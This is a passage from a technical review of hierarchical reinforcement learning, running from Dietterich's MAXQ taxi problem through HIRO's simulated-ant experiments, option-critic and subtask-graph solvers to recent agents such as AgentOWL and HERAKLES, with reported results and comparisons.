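| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

The largest saving is in Navigate. The best route to red is the same whether or not a passenger is on board, so the agent only has to store a value for each combination of taxi cell, target and move, which gives 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 entries. Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, which doesn't require thinking about where the car is.

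Dietterich gives exact conditions for leaving something out. Suppose the state consists of variables x, which the subtask keeps, and variables y, which it drops. Two things must hold for every action the subtask can use:

- The probabilities of the next x and of the action's duration depend on the current x but not on y.
- The reward depends on x but not on y.

The saving at Root relies on a different condition. Wherever the taxi starts, Get finishes with the taxi at the passenger's starting location. The total reward for the delivery therefore depends only on that location and the destination, so 4 × 4 = 16 entries are enough. This saving disappears if the agent discounts later rewards, because the taxi's starting cell affects how long Get takes and so how heavily the delivery reward is discounted. Root needs no entries for Put, because the episode ends when Put does. When the conditions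 hold, MAXQ provably converges to the same policy as it would with the full tables.

### Learning curves

For the experiments, Dietterich made the taxi problem harder. Each move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to the left or right of that direction. Once the taxi had moved one cell with the passenger on board, the passenger changed their destination with probability 0.3. He tuned each learner separately and averaged 100 runs.

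Every version of MAXQ started better than flat Q-learning because the hierarchy rules out many mistakes, such as trying to put down a passenger the taxi hasn't picked up. Without state abstraction, MAXQ took longer than flat Q-learning to converge, and the flat learner overtook it. With abstraction, MAXQ reached the best result its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and the flat learner took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. The flat learner then did better, because a MAXQ taxi that has committed to Navigate(blue) keeps driving to blue even after the passenger asks for green.

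Dietterich removed this disadvantage by relaxing the hierarchy during training. At first, the taxi had to complete each subtask it started. Over the first 50 episodes, the number of steps before it could reconsider fell from 500 to 1, so that it eventually chose again at every level after every move. This extends the interruption of options to all levels. Performance dropped temporarily because the agent had to learn values for states where it had never had a choice, then rose to the optimum. The agent still learned faster than the one that always finished its subtasks.

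MAXQ's results were more mixed in two mazes. In a 10 by 10 grid with landmarks as intermediate targets, MAXQ again learned more slowly than the flat learner until state abstraction was added, which made it about three times as fast as the flat learner but left its final routes about one step longer on average. In the other maze, which had long hallways full of obstacles, state abstraction could remove almost nothing, and MAXQ used 52,043 table entries against fewer than 16,704 for the flat learner. It still learned about ten times as fast. Its subtasks included following a wall and backing away from an obstacle, so the programmer had already supplied much of the solution. The gain in the taxi problem came largely from state abstraction, but a detailed enough hierarchy can also help without it.

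### Solving a subtask on its own terms

MAXQ converges to a weaker kind of optimum than the one reinforcement learning usually aims for. Dietterich distinguishes three:

- A fully optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy.
- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows.
- A recursively optimal policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

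The difference between full and hierarchical optimality is the expressiveness gap in the regret equation. A recursively optimal policy can lose more reward than a hierarchically optimal one, even when the hierarchy allows a perfect solution.

In Dietterich's example, a robot in the left of two rooms must reach a goal in the right one. An upper and a lower door connect the rooms, and every move costs 1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The programmer defines a subtask, Exit, that ends at either door with an option reward of 0. If the robot is 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, Exit's best policy is to leave by the lower door because it is nearer. The whole journey then takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves, compared with 4 + 2 = 6 through the upper door.

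Changing the option rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one fixes this, because Exit then compares −6 with −8 and picks the upper door. But these rewards are the values of the rest of the task, which the agent was supposed to learn, and they would be wrong if the goal moved to the bottom of the room. The programmer could start with guesses and have the agent correct them after each round of learning, as Dean and Lin had proposed in 1995. This eventually reaches the hierarchical optimum, but the agent has to solve the problem repeatedly, which can take longer than solving the flat version once.

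The agent wastes two moves, but it can use the same policy for Exit wherever the goal is. A hierarchically optimal policy for Exit would depend on the goal's location, so the agent would need to learn a version for each location. Dietterich concludes that an agent can't, in general, have both hierarchical optimality and state abstraction. He prefers abstraction because it speeds up learning so much.

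The taxi problem avoids the conflict because each of its subtasks can end with the taxi in only one place. The conflict arises when a subtask has several possible endings and some are better than others for the rest of the task. Defining the endings wrongly can do even more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. The robot will usually walk back out through the nearest door. Root then sends it in again, and the two subtasks alternate forever.

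### Changing the taxi's world

Choosing a different one of the four locations as the destination requires no new learning, because the target is an input to Navigate. Adding a fifth location does, because each target has its own table and the agent has no values for driving to a place it has never had as a target. If passengers can travel to and from the new location, MAXQ needs 793 entries instead of 632, and a flat learner needs 4,500 instead of 3,000. All the old MAXQ entries remain valid, so the agent has to learn only the 161 new ones. Someone has to add the location to the list of targets, but the structure of the hierarchy stays the same.

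Dietterich didn't test a blocked road, but his definitions show what would happen. A new wall changes where a move leads from a given cell, and Navigate already uses the taxi's cell, so the abstraction remains valid. The stored values are out of date, though, so the taxi drives into the wall, losing a point each time, and gradually learns a way around. Get and Put both benefit because they share Navigate. A flat learner stores the route separately for each of the 20 combinations of passenger position and destination, and has to correct them all.

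Other kinds of blockage do require the programmer to change the hierarchy. If a bridge is closed only to taxis carrying a passenger, the result of a move depends on whether the passenger is on board. Navigate leaves this out, which violates the condition for abstraction. The agent would average its experience of the open and closed bridge and could choose badly in both cases, so the programmer has to add the passenger back to Navigate's inputs. A different problem arises if walls cut off the red location. Navigate(red) ends only when the taxi reaches red, so a taxi that must finish each subtask would drive around indefinitely. The programmer has to let the subtask end in failure as well.

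Adding a second passenger raises the number of states from 500 to 10,000 if the taxi can carry both at once. Navigate still needs only 400 entries, but the programmer must redesign the levels above it. Get and Put need a parameter that identifies the passenger. Delivering one passenger no longer ends the episode, so Root must store the value of what remains after Put, which was always zero before. The condition for ending Root must also change.

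Dietterich describes a version of the taxi problem in which each move uses a unit of fuel. If the taxi runs out before the delivery, it loses 20 points and the episode ends. The programmer adds a subtask, Refuel, which Root can call and which uses Navigate to reach a filling station. Much of the existing hierarchy stays in place, but Navigate's state abstraction fails because its rewards no longer depend only on the taxi's cell and the target. The same move from the same cell now loses 1 point with a full tank and 21 with an almost empty one.

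Adding the fuel level to Navigate's inputs would restore the predictions, but with ten fuel levels its table would be ten times as large. It would also be pointless, because no route adds fuel to the tank. In Dietterich's solution, the programmer divides the reward. Navigate receives the penalty for each move, and Root receives the penalty for running out of fuel, because Root is where the agent decides whether to refuel. Dietterich calls the question of how to divide the reward the hierarchical credit assignment problem, and leaves open how an agent could do it by itself.

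### Learning the models and the hierarchy

*Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* (Winder, Milani and colleagues, 2019) addressed some of these weaknesses with a method called PALM. Each subtask in PALM is a small decision problem with a learned model of where its actions lead and what rewards they bring. The agent can therefore plan within a subtask without computing values all the way down to the primitive actions, which MAXQ requires. Each subtask also has separate conditions for success and failure. When a subtask fails, control returns to the level above, where the agent makes a new plan.

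Because the models are separate, the agent can reuse one in another task. On a 20 by 20 taxi grid, an agent that started with a finished navigation model performed better from the start and converged sooner than one that also had to learn navigation. Winder and colleagues also argue that a designer could add a Refuel subtask without disturbing the other models, although they didn't run that experiment. The designer would still have to recognise that the taxi needs to refuel.

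PALM can also use a hierarchy learned by a program. Winder and colleagues used HierGen, an algorithm that works out which actions depend on which features of the state from recordings of an agent solving a task. On the taxi problem with one passenger who may change destination, the learned hierarchy performed about as well as Dietterich's after a fraction of the experience. With two such passengers it did worse than Dietterich's, and it fell further behind with three and four. The learned hierarchy placed the decision to put a passenger down at the top level, which slowed the agent when there were several passengers to consider. Dietterich's hierarchy keeps that decision inside Put.

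HierGen did worse still on a simulated house in which a robot pushes blocks into rooms of the same colour. When the recordings came from two houses with the same numbers of rooms and blocks but different colours and door positions, it found no subtasks and returned a flat list of primitive actions. PALM still learned faster with this list than with the hierarchy the researchers had designed, which took more steps than ordinary Q-learning. It learned fastest with a new hierarchy that the researchers designed after studying the other two. This one wrapped each primitive action in a small subtask that left out irrelevant features and excluded illegal moves.

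## The simulated ant: which part of a hierarchy does the work

In the taxi problem, a programmer chose the subtasks and the agent learned how to carry them out. Researchers often use a simulated four-legged robot called the ant to test agents that must find their own subtasks. The agent sets the torque at each of the ant's eight joints ten times a second, so even walking in a straight line takes many coordinated choices.

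*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated ant in three navigation tasks of 500 steps each. The ant succeeds if it finishes within 5 units of a target.

- In Ant Maze, the ant walks round a U-shaped corridor to the far end.
- In Ant Push, a movable block stands in the way. An ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block into the passage and closes it. It has to go round to the left first and push the block to the right.
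- In Ant Fall, a chasm separates the ant from the target. The ant has to push a block into the chasm and walk across it.

At every step, the agent receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the target. This reward is misleading because each of the three routes starts with a detour that takes the ant further away. A flat agent made almost no progress on any of them.

### A new goal every ten steps

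The agent that Nachum and colleagues built, HIRO, has two networks. Every ten steps, the high-level policy outputs a goal, which is a change in the position and orientation of the ant's body and limbs. A fixed formula then keeps the goal at the same point in space while the ant moves:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

If the goal is six units ahead and the ant advances by one, the goal becomes five units ahead. The low-level policy observes the state and the goal, sets the torques, and earns an option reward equal to minus the distance that remains:

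r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

The high-level policy learns from the task reward, summed over the ten steps. It makes 50 decisions in an episode instead of 500.

The option reward gives the low-level policy something to learn from long before the ant gets near the target. An earlier method, FeUdal Networks, instead expresses goals in an internal code that the agent has to learn. When Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a learned code like this, its success rate fell to zero on all three navigation tasks.

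With the original goals, HIRO reached 99% success on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall. Each figure is an average over ten runs, using the best policy each run produced within 10 million steps (about twelve days of simulated time).

### Old records and a changing low-level policy

HIRO needs relatively little experience because it stores what happened and learns from it repeatedly. Reusing old experience doesn't harm the low-level policy, since a given set of torques moves the ant in the same way whichever policy chose them, but it causes problems for the high-level policy.

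Suppose that early in training the high-level policy sets a goal six units ahead, and the ant stumbles and ends up one unit to the left. The stored record links that goal with a poor result. A million steps later the ant can walk, and the same goal takes it six units ahead, but the old record still counts against that goal. Because the same goal leads to different results as the ant learns, the high-level policy faces an environment that keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

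HIRO corrects the record by relabelling the goal. It looks for a goal that would lead the current low-level policy to choose the torques that the ant actually used. In the example, "one to the left" probably fits those torques better than "six ahead", so the record now links a goal of one unit left with an arrival one unit left, which is accurate. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that the ant actually made, and eight random goals close to that movement. It keeps the candidate g̃ with the smallest value of

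Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action that the current low-level policy would take in the same state.

Without relabelling, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks but much worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the low-level policy on random goals for 2 million steps and then freezing it, which removes the need for relabelling. This worked better than relabelling in a simpler task, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. It worked worse on the harder navigation tasks, probably because they need different movements at different stages and a frozen policy can't learn from the later stages.

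Another kind of relabelling, called hindsight, replaces the goal with the place the ant actually reached. On Ant Maze, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both kinds sped up learning and that HIRO's did better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, point out that hindsight records only the place reached, so it cannot distinguish two policies that arrive at the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10 on the way.

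### Taking the hierarchy apart

HIRO's success did not show why the hierarchy helped. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues separated four possible reasons and tested them on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. They simplified the goals to horizontal positions and ran each agent five times for up to 10 million steps.

| Possible benefit | Why it might help | Finding |
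|---|---|---|
| Learning from longer steps | Rewards reach earlier decisions faster | Helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit from multi-step rewards |
| Exploring with longer steps | The ant keeps going one way instead of jittering | Helps, and also helps flat agents |
| Learning about meaningful actions | "Two units left" predicts later reward better than a joint torque does | Negligible |
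| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random goals take the ant to new places, while random torques make it twitch | Helps, and also helps flat agents |

Nachum and colleagues started with the length of the high-level policy's decisions. HIRO normally uses ten steps both for the stretch of experience each high-level update covers and for the time the ant pursues one goal while gathering experience. They varied these two lengths independently.

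Updates that covered more than one step were crucial on Ant Maze and Ant Push, but making them longer still gave no consistent gain. Pursuing each goal for longer tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Even so, an agent that picked a new goal at every step often made real progress, while ordinary flat agents made almost none, so longer decisions account for only part of the difference between hierarchical and flat agents.

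The next experiment separated hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration. Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent still had to learn which torques to apply, without goals to simplify the problem. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind HIRO even with good data.

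It did about as well as HIRO on three of the tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. To do this it needed multi-step rewards, which sum the real rewards over several steps and then add an estimate of the rest. Three steps worked best. A flat agent that had multi-step rewards but gathered all its own data still made almost no progress.

This left the question of whether flat agents could gather equally good data. Nachum and colleagues designed two methods for it, both with three-step rewards:

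- Explore & Exploit trains one flat agent on the task reward and another on reaching random goals. Every few steps, it chooses at random which of them controls the ant, picking the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time. Both learn from the same stored experience.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task reward and hands control to a random one every few steps. It has no goals at all.

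Both methods performed about as well as HIRO, except for Explore & Exploit in the block-pushing maze and Switching Ensemble on Ant Push. Leaving one agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration.

The experiments show that these tasks don't require a trained high-level policy, but they don't show that one ordinary flat network is enough. Explore & Exploit drops only HIRO's learned choice of goals and keeps a goal-reaching policy much like HIRO's low-level one. Both alternatives to HIRO also train several policies, and like HIRO, they did worse when these were merged into a single network with several outputs. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to hierarchies whose high-level decisions last a fixed number of steps, and they didn't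 test whether skills transfer to new tasks.

### When the data already exists

Poor exploration can't explain the failures Park and colleagues found in offline learning, because their recordings already covered the behaviour the tasks required.

The combination-lock experiment supports the explanation that errors accumulate along the chain of estimates. The learner that looked one step ahead matched its own training targets about as closely as the one that looked 64 steps ahead. But its estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

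Park and colleagues distinguish two horizons. The value horizon is the number of successive estimates that reward information must pass through. The policy horizon is the distance between the current state and the policy's goal. Even with perfect values, a policy with a distant goal has to learn a complicated rule, because the right torque now depends on everything that must happen between the current state and the goal.

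They shortened each horizon separately on the four robotics tasks. Updating a flat agent over several steps shortens only the value horizon, and it improved results considerably on many tasks with the same size of network. To shorten only the policy horizon, they trained two levels by imitation. The high-level policy predicted a state some steps ahead on the way to the goal, and the low-level policy copied the recorded actions that led to such a state. This helped on a different set of tasks. On the task of moving eight cubes, it was hard to get any success without shortening the policy horizon.

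Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both:

1. The high-level policy, trained by imitation, proposes several nearby subgoals.
2. A value function, which learns over many steps at a time, scores each proposal.
3. The low-level policy heads for the subgoal with the highest score.

Only SHARSA, counting a variant that also scores low-level actions, achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and it did not master all of them. Two levels shorten the chain of estimates but don't remove it, and the method assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

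In both the 2019 and 2025 results, flat agents learned better when each update shortened the value horizon by adding up several real rewards. The results differ on whether a second level makes learning easier once good data is available. In 2019, the shadow agent did nearly as well as HIRO without a second level, but in 2025, the agents that moved eight cubes needed one.

The tasks probably explain the difference. In HIRO's versions of Ant Push and Ant Fall, the target never moves, so a flat policy has to learn only one route. Park and colleagues required their agents to reach any of many goals, including arrangements of cubes that take a long sequence of moves. The two papers also differ in how their agents get data. An ant that gathers its own data must explore well enough to find a good route. A billion recorded steps remove that problem, and the effects of the long horizon become visible.

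### Options learned from task reward alone

HIRO's low-level policy depends on an option reward that its designers defined. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method that doesn't use one. The designer chooses only the number of options, and any option may start in any state. The agent learns the high-level policy together with each option's policy and termination condition, all from the task reward.

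The update to an option's policy favours actions that increase the reward for the whole task. The update to its termination condition depends on Q(s, o), the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s), the value of choosing again. It makes o more likely to end in s if Q(s, o) is below V(s), and less likely if Q(s, o) is above V(s).

Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four-rooms grid. They kept the goal in a doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved it to a random cell in one of the rooms. Over 350 runs, the option-critic agent learned the first task about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Its learned options ended mostly near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways for it. The walls did not move, so the experiment tested a new goal in the same layout.

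An agent with eight options did better than DQN, a well-known flat agent, on the Atari games Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not on Ms. Pacman. When the agent had only two options on Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

However, the termination rule shrinks options towards single steps if the high-level policy always picks the best option. V(s) is then the value of that option, so Q(s, o) can never exceed it, and the rule can make an option more likely to end but never less likely. The task reward does not prevent this, because primitive actions alone can in principle solve any task.

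Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the rule, so that the agent tends to keep an option whose value is close to the best. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a later version of this idea, the deliberation cost, which sets how much better another option must be to replace the current one. In both cases the designer supplies the preference for long options, so the hierarchy no longer comes from the task reward alone.

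Option-critic also struggled with the ant. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions in 2018, and none performed reasonably. They suggest that an option can hardly learn to walk when it learns only from the reward for the whole task.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) returned to a separate option reward but left the agent to find its own goals. The agent, H2O2, plays the Hard Eight, a set of first-person 3D tasks with rare rewards and randomly generated scenes. H2O2 picks two moments from its stored experience and trains its low-level policy to get from the earlier one to the later one, which serves as the goal. It favours stretches of experience that contain task reward. The high-level policy can select either a goal or a primitive action, and a goal lasts for at most seven steps.

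H2O2 performed about as well as Muesli, a strong flat agent, and was slightly ahead more often than behind. It used its hierarchy sparingly. Across the versions Avila Pires and colleagues tested, the high-level policy typically made a decision every 1 to 2.5 steps on average.

Giving the agent more hierarchy usually made it worse:

- Raising the limit on an option from 7 steps to 16 lowered the score, and 32 steps lowered it further. With the limit at 32, the agent spent about half of its first 2 billion frames on goals that it couldn't reach.
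- Lowering the discount factor encouraged the agent to use longer options, but the score fell.
- Describing goals with 48 numbers instead of 32 hurt performance, and so did using 16. The agent also did best when training squeezed the goals into a simple, compact range.

Avila Pires and colleagues conclude that options help only if they make the high-level policy's problem easier than the original one. They expect many of the difficulties with options to disappear if a designer limits the agent to a few well-chosen ones. But the designer would then have to know in advance which options to choose, which learning them was supposed to make unnecessary.

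### Goals with predictable results

The changing low-level policy remained a problem in 2026. Liu and Jing identified a side effect of HIRO's relabelling. Once HIRO replaces "six ahead" with "one to the left", the record no longer directly updates the value of "six ahead", even though the high-level policy chose that goal and may choose it again.

The HTB method also learns the value of the original goal, one primitive step at a time. This value depends on how many steps remain before the next high-level decision. The agent updates its estimate for six steps left from its estimate for five, and its estimate for one step left from the value of the next goal. This works with old records because the result of a single action depends on the state and the torques, not on the goal the ant was pursuing.

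HTB gives these updates 5% of the weight and relabelled updates like HIRO's the other 95%. This mix raised success on Ant Fall by 19 percentage points compared with relabelled updates alone. Over five runs of 10 million steps, HTB reached 32.8% on Ant Fall, against 9.6% for HIRO. On Ant Push it reached 14% against zero, but the runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) changed how the high-level policy chooses goals. They argue that a good goal should be predictable as well as reachable. For example, an ant might get through a narrow doorway only half the time but reliably reach a nearby junction.

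Their method trains an extra network to predict where the ant will be ten steps after receiving a goal. The prediction is a spread of possible positions, and the method defines

Φ(s, g) = −β × (variance of the predicted positions)

It then adds γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g) to the high-level policy's reward, where s′ and g′ are the next state and goal. The intermediate terms cancel when summed over an episode, which is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. The factor β must stay small enough for the task reward to dominate.

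After 5 million steps, S3 succeeded on Ant Fall 37.4% of the time and HIRO 5.9%. HRAC, which restricts goals to places within a set number of steps, never succeeded. On Ant Push, the success rates of S3, HIRO and HRAC were too close to separate, at 18.6%, 13.4% and 18.0%, and on Ant Maze all three were near 80%. This pattern fits Srivastava and Jerath's explanation that walking along a corridor is already predictable, whereas a small error in placing the block on Ant Fall can make the task impossible.

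HIRO's own scores vary so much between papers that they make a poor fixed standard.

| HIRO as run by | Steps | Runs | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues, 2018 | 10 million | 10 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Liu and Jing | 10 million | 5 | – | 0% | 9.6% |
| Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | 5 | 79% | 13.4% | 5.9% |

Some of the gap comes from scoring, since the 2018 figures use the best policy from each run, and some comes from shorter training. Even so, both 2026 methods score below the original HIRO on Ant Fall, so their gains are reliable only against the versions tested alongside them.

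In the setting Srivastava and Jerath describe as non-stationary, only the ant's own skill changes. The corridor, the block and the chasm behave the same way throughout training and testing. A heavier block would change where the ant ends up after a push, so the network that predicts those positions would have to relearn them.

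## Subtask graphs: new combinations of known subtasks

The ant trained and tested in the same mazes, so those experiments provide little evidence about new tasks built from familiar parts. Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) tested such tasks directly in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*. They gave an agent skills that already worked and a diagram of a task it had never seen, then scored it without any practice on that task.

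A subtask graph is a diagram that lists the subtasks, the reward for each, and each subtask's precondition, which is what the agent must have done first. Preconditions can combine subtasks with "and", "or" and "not". A subtask is eligible if its precondition holds and the agent hasn't done it yet. The graph doesn't specify the steps, and time is limited, so the agent has to work out which subtasks to do and in what order.

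### A graph worked by hand

Sohn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that has one egg left, enough for an omelette or an egg sandwich but not both. In the invented version used here, the robot has eight minutes to make breakfast.

| Subtask | Precondition | Reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice bread | None | 0 | 2 |
| Light gas ring | None | 0 | 1 |
| Heat electric plate | None | 0 | 4 |
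| Microwave egg | Not egg sandwich | 1 | 2 |
| Make egg sandwich | Sliced bread, and (gas ring or electric plate), and not microwaved egg | 5 | 5 |

A greedy robot, which always takes the eligible subtask with the largest reward, microwaves the egg. It earns 1 point and can no longer make the sandwich. The best plan is to slice the bread, light the gas ring and make the sandwich, which takes exactly eight minutes and earns 5 points. Using the electric plate instead of the gas ring would take eleven minutes.

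To find such plans, Sohn and colleagues first wrote a fixed rule called graph reward propagation. It estimates how much each subtask would add to a modified total, in which the agent gets half of a subtask's reward for making it eligible and half for doing it. Under strict logic, slicing the bread would add nothing, because the sandwich still needs heat. The rule therefore replaces "and" and "or" with smooth functions that rise a little as each condition is met. The score of subtask i is

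score(i) = ½ rᵢ + ½ Σₖ rₖ × ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ

where rₖ is the reward for subtask k, eₖ is its smoothed eligibility, and xᵢ is 1 if subtask i is done and 0 if not. The derivative measures how strongly doing i helps to make k eligible.

With the smoothing constants from one of the paper's test worlds, the derivative of the sandwich's eligibility at the start is 0.21 for the bread, 0.11 for each source of heat and −0.21 for the microwave. The bread counts twice as much as either source of heat because both ways of making the sandwich need it. The scores are:

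- slice bread: ½ × 5 × 0.21 = 0.53
- light gas ring: 0.26
- heat electric plate: 0.26
- microwave egg: ½ × 1 − 0.53 = −0.03

The rule picks subtasks at random but favours high scores, so it is most likely to slice the bread and least likely to microwave the egg. It can't rank the gas ring against the electric plate, because the graph doesn't include how long each subtask takes.

### Training the solver

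The neural subtask graph solver, the agent's high-level policy, adds this missing information. One part of the network processes the graph, passing information up from preconditions to the subtasks that depend on them, then passing rewards back down. Another part uses a map of the world to estimate how much effort it would take to reach each subtask. The network adds the scores from the two parts and chooses a subtask, which a separately trained low-level policy carries out.

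Training the solver on task reward alone barely worked, so Sohn and colleagues first trained it to imitate graph reward propagation and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning.

Sohn and colleagues used two grid worlds. In Mining, the agent gathers materials and crafts items by recipes based on those in Minecraft. The researchers cut 640 graphs out of one large graph with 26 subtasks, so each item has the same recipe in every graph where it appears, and the graphs differ only in which items they include and in the exact rewards. They used 200 of the graphs for training and 440 for testing.

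Playground is a stricter test because the same subtask can have different, randomly generated preconditions in each graph. Some graphs also contain distractors that, like the microwaved egg, give an immediate reward but can block a larger one. The researchers trained the solver on 500 graphs and tested it on 2,000 others, some of them larger. In the results below, 0 is the score of an agent that picks eligible subtasks at random, and 1 is the best possible score, found by exhaustive search.

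| Playground test graphs | Solver | Fixed rule | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 subtasks in 4 layers, as in training | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.164 |
| 15 subtasks in 4 layers | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.144 |
| 16 subtasks in 5 layers | 0.715 | 0.623 | 0.178 |
| 16 subtasks in 6 layers | 0.527 | 0.424 | 0.228 |

On the Mining test graphs, the solver earned 8.19 points on average, compared with 6.16 for the fixed rule, 3.39 for the greedy agent and 2.79 for random choice. A solver trained without the imitation stage scored only 0.046 on the smallest Playground graphs. Most of the ability to handle new graphs therefore came from a hand-designed rule. Fine-tuning and the map added about 0.1.

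The solver generalised well to new combinations but less well to longer chains. Its score fell by about a third when the graphs grew from four layers to six, although they had only three more subtasks. A conventional tree search needed about 32,000 simulations to match the solver on Playground. Combining the solver with tree search raised the score to about 0.97 with 33,000 simulations, while exhaustive search took about 648 million simulations.

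The comparison agent had no graph and practised on each test task separately. It scored 0.346 on the smallest graphs, while a solver that also practised scored 0.828. The solver had both the graph and training on many graphs, so the gap reflects their combined value.

### Working without the graph

Sohn and colleagues gave their agent the graph, including the rewards, and a low-level policy that could already carry out every subtask. At each step, the agent also observed which subtasks were complete and which were eligible.

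A follow-up, *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020), removed the graph. The agent explores a new task for a few episodes and records which subtasks were complete and which were eligible at each moment. It then looks for a logical rule f for each subtask that satisfies

eₜ = f(xₜ) at every recorded step t

where xₜ lists the completed subtasks and eₜ is 1 if the subtask in question was eligible. A decision tree finds a simple rule that fits. The agent estimates each subtask's reward by averaging what it received, assembles the rules into a graph, and uses graph reward propagation to act on it.

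In the breakfast example, the robot would see that the sandwich is not eligible with sliced bread alone, becomes eligible once the gas ring is lit, and stops being eligible if the egg goes into the microwave. A robot that never tried the electric plate could conclude that only gas works. The agent therefore earns an exploration bonus for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks, and the bonus is larger when rarely eligible subtasks become available.

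The researchers also tested a version of the method on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players must construct certain buildings before they can produce certain units. After 20 episodes, the inferred rules covered the game's 163 preconditions with more than 94% precision (the share of "eligible" predictions that were correct) and 96% recall (the share of eligible cases that the rules found). The agent won more often than a hierarchical agent that learned without inferring a graph, partly because it skipped buildings it didn't need.

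*Fast Inference and Transfer of Compositional Task Structures for Few-shot Task Generalization* (2022) extends the approach by storing graphs and experience from earlier tasks. The agent uses them to guide its exploration of a new task and to make a better first guess at that task's graph.

These agents still depend on the list of subtasks. If the gas bottle is sometimes empty and no subtask covers refilling it, the same completed subtasks will sometimes make the sandwich eligible and sometimes not, so no rule based only on the listed subtasks can fit both outcomes.

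They also depend on the low-level policies. If the robot has the right graph but its policy for making sandwiches doesn't work, the sandwich's 5 points still raise the scores of the bread and the heat. The robot will then probably prepare for a subtask it can't carry out and earn nothing, when it could have earned 1 point by microwaving the egg.

### Learning options and their effects together

In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) built AgentOWL, an agent that learns its own options and a model of what they do. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, three Atari games where exploration is especially hard. Instead of the screen image, the agent receives a list of objects and their positions, and a list of goals such as touching a particular platform. It learns one option per goal, starting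 with the easiest, and each option can call earlier ones.

AgentOWL's world model predicts which goals will be satisfied when an option ends, ignoring the individual movements in between. A language model writes possible conditions for an option's success. These become short programs, which the agent weights by how well they fit its experience. The world model initially assumes that an option affects only its own goal, which reduces the experience it needs.

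The agent practises in this model, where each attempt lasts at most four steps, and uses the resulting policy to decide what to try in the real game. It gradually stops relying on the model, so errors in the model don't have to limit the final option. If no option reaches a new goal reliably, a language model suggests an earlier goal to reach first, and the agent trains a new option to get from there to the new goal. To limit the non-stationarity that was a problem in HIRO, an option doesn't learn from episodes that used lower options still in early training.

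Agents without options did better early on but stopped improving because they never found a sequence of moves that reached the harder goals. AgentOWL mastered the most goals in the end. Piriyakulkij and colleagues counted a goal as mastered at a 50% success rate, which may be too low for long chains of options.

They also moved the starting point in Private Eye and tested three goals that AgentOWL had already mastered. It reached them 2%, 1% and 26% of the time. They then trained and added an option that led from the new starting point to the old one, and AgentOWL reached all three goals every time without more training. The flat agent scored zero, but it didn't receive this option, so the test isn't a fair comparison of the two. It does show that lacking one skill can keep an agent from using others it has already learned.

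AgentOWL still needs a person to choose the goals and order them by difficulty. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also assume fewer than 100 goals, because training takes more computation as the number of goals grows.

### Turning mastered goals into single skills

Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested HERAKLES, an agent whose set of skills grows during training, in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They removed the enemies and added a text description of each scene. The high-level policy is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained further with reinforcement learning, and the low-level policy is a network with 2 million parameters.

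At first, the high-level policy can choose only primitive actions. Suppose it makes a wooden pickaxe by collecting wood, placing a table and crafting. HERAKLES records all the primitive actions from this attempt as one sequence labelled "make wood pickaxe" and trains the low-level policy on it. Once the low-level policy can do the whole sequence, the high-level policy can call it as a single skill. Another network estimates how likely the low-level policy is to achieve each goal from the current state, and HERAKLES mostly offers skills that are likely to work.

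After 30,000 high-level steps, Carta and colleagues tested the agent on goals it had never trained on. They compared HERAKLES with FeUdal Networks and with POAD, which uses the same language model but can choose only primitive actions. The figures are average success rates over four runs.

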